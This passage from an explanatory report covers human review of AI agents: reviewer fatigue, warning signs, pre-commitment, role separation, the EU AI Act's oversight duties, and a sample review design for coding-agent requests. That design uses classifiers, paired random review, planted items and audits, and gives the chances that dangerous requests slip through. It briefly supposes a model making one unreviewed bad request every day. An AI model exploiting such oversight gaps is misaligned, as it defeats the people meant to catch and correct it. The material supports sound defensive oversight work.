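| Automated filter | Large volumes | The same blind spot every time | Computing, wrongful blocks | Strong in the maker's test, weaker in an independent one |

A team whose reviewers miss most bad items should start with filtering and better information, because reordering the queue cannot make up for a low detection rate. Random order helps more when reviewers perform well while fresh but poorly when tired.

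Checking an agent's work can take more time than the agent saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He sees commercial pressure not to count those hours.

### Warning signs and the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring reviewers for possible signs of fading attention, such as shorter review times with an unchanged approval rate, fewer disagreements with the agent, or fewer requests for more information when the stakes rise.

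These signals take little effort to collect but are easy to misread. English breast-screening readers sped up with no measurable loss of sensitivity, so a rule based on speed would have raised a false alarm. Reviewers should also disagree with an agent less often if the agent improves. A warning sign is therefore a good reason to plant more test items or audit more decisions, but it is weak evidence that someone has stopped paying attention.

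Some other proposals require deliberate effort from reviewers. In pre-commitment, reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This works better for a loan application than for a shell command, because a reviewer can't judge a command without seeing it. With reasoning probes, reviewers answer questions such as what assumption their approval rests on. At a hundred prompts a day, reviewers would click through these too, so Mitchell and colleagues reserve them for high-stakes moments. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

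Role separation means that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval. Most users of coding agents do benefit, because they want the task finished. A company can give the riskiest approvals to someone else, but a developer working alone cannot.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, role separation, planted items and audits keep working even when a reviewer's judgment has declined, because they do not rely on the reviewer noticing the decline. That is a good reason to prefer them to training in self-monitoring, since most developers in the file-order experiment saw no effect of file position on their own work. However, Mitchell and colleagues compiled these measures from earlier research and did not test them together.

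### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

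The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These organisations must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, which would give auditors a record to sample from.

Article 14 does not mention fatigue, limit workload, set a minimum hit rate, or require random order or planted items. It requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must then verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important, given how few of the nurses' second checks were independent. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

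These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, says late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Checking whether human oversight is effective will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover a duty to provide effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that a tired reviewer will press it when needed. Planting known errors among the items under review would at least let the inspector measure how often reviewers catch them, and random audits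 would show some of the errors that reviewers had missed.

### A combination for one team

Suppose four people oversee coding agents that make 1,000 requests a day. If they approve each one individually at 16 seconds, the median for the conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the work takes 4.4 hours a day in total. They could spend about the same time as follows:

1. A classifier checks every request, and fixed rules block the most dangerous kinds outright.
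2. Of the requests that the classifier allows, rules send people the 100 or so with the most serious consequences, such as deletions and changes to live systems.
3. Software assigns each of these to two people at random and hides their decisions from each other. Either can block it. Each person sees 50 requests a day in two shuffled batches of 25, with a break between them.
4. Each person also gets one planted item a day, which makes 50 in ten working weeks.
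5. One person audits 30 of the roughly 900 requests that nobody reviewed, at five minutes each.

At 33 seconds per decision, the median for Hossain and colleagues' fullest display, the paired reviews take 1.8 hours. The audits take another 2.5.

The next table shows the chance that a dangerous request gets through before any audit. It assumes that the rules send 90% of the dangerous requests that the classifier allows to human reviewers, and that the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.3.

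| | Each reviewer blocks 60% | Each reviewer blocks 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses 11% | 3% | 9% |
| Classifier misses 50% | 15% | 40% |

Yan's participants achieved the 60% figure in a short test with many bad requests. It may be too high here, because requests that fool the classifier also tend to fool people. The planted items would show which column is more accurate for this team.

The audit would have a 3% chance of catching a single bad request that nobody reviewed. If a model made one such request every working day for four weeks, the audit would have a 46% chance of catching at least one.

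The main drawback is delay, because a request may wait half a day for its batch. If that is too long, the team can review serious requests as they arrive and give up the shuffling. The team would still have the second reviewer and the random assignment, and nobody would review more than 25 requests without a break.
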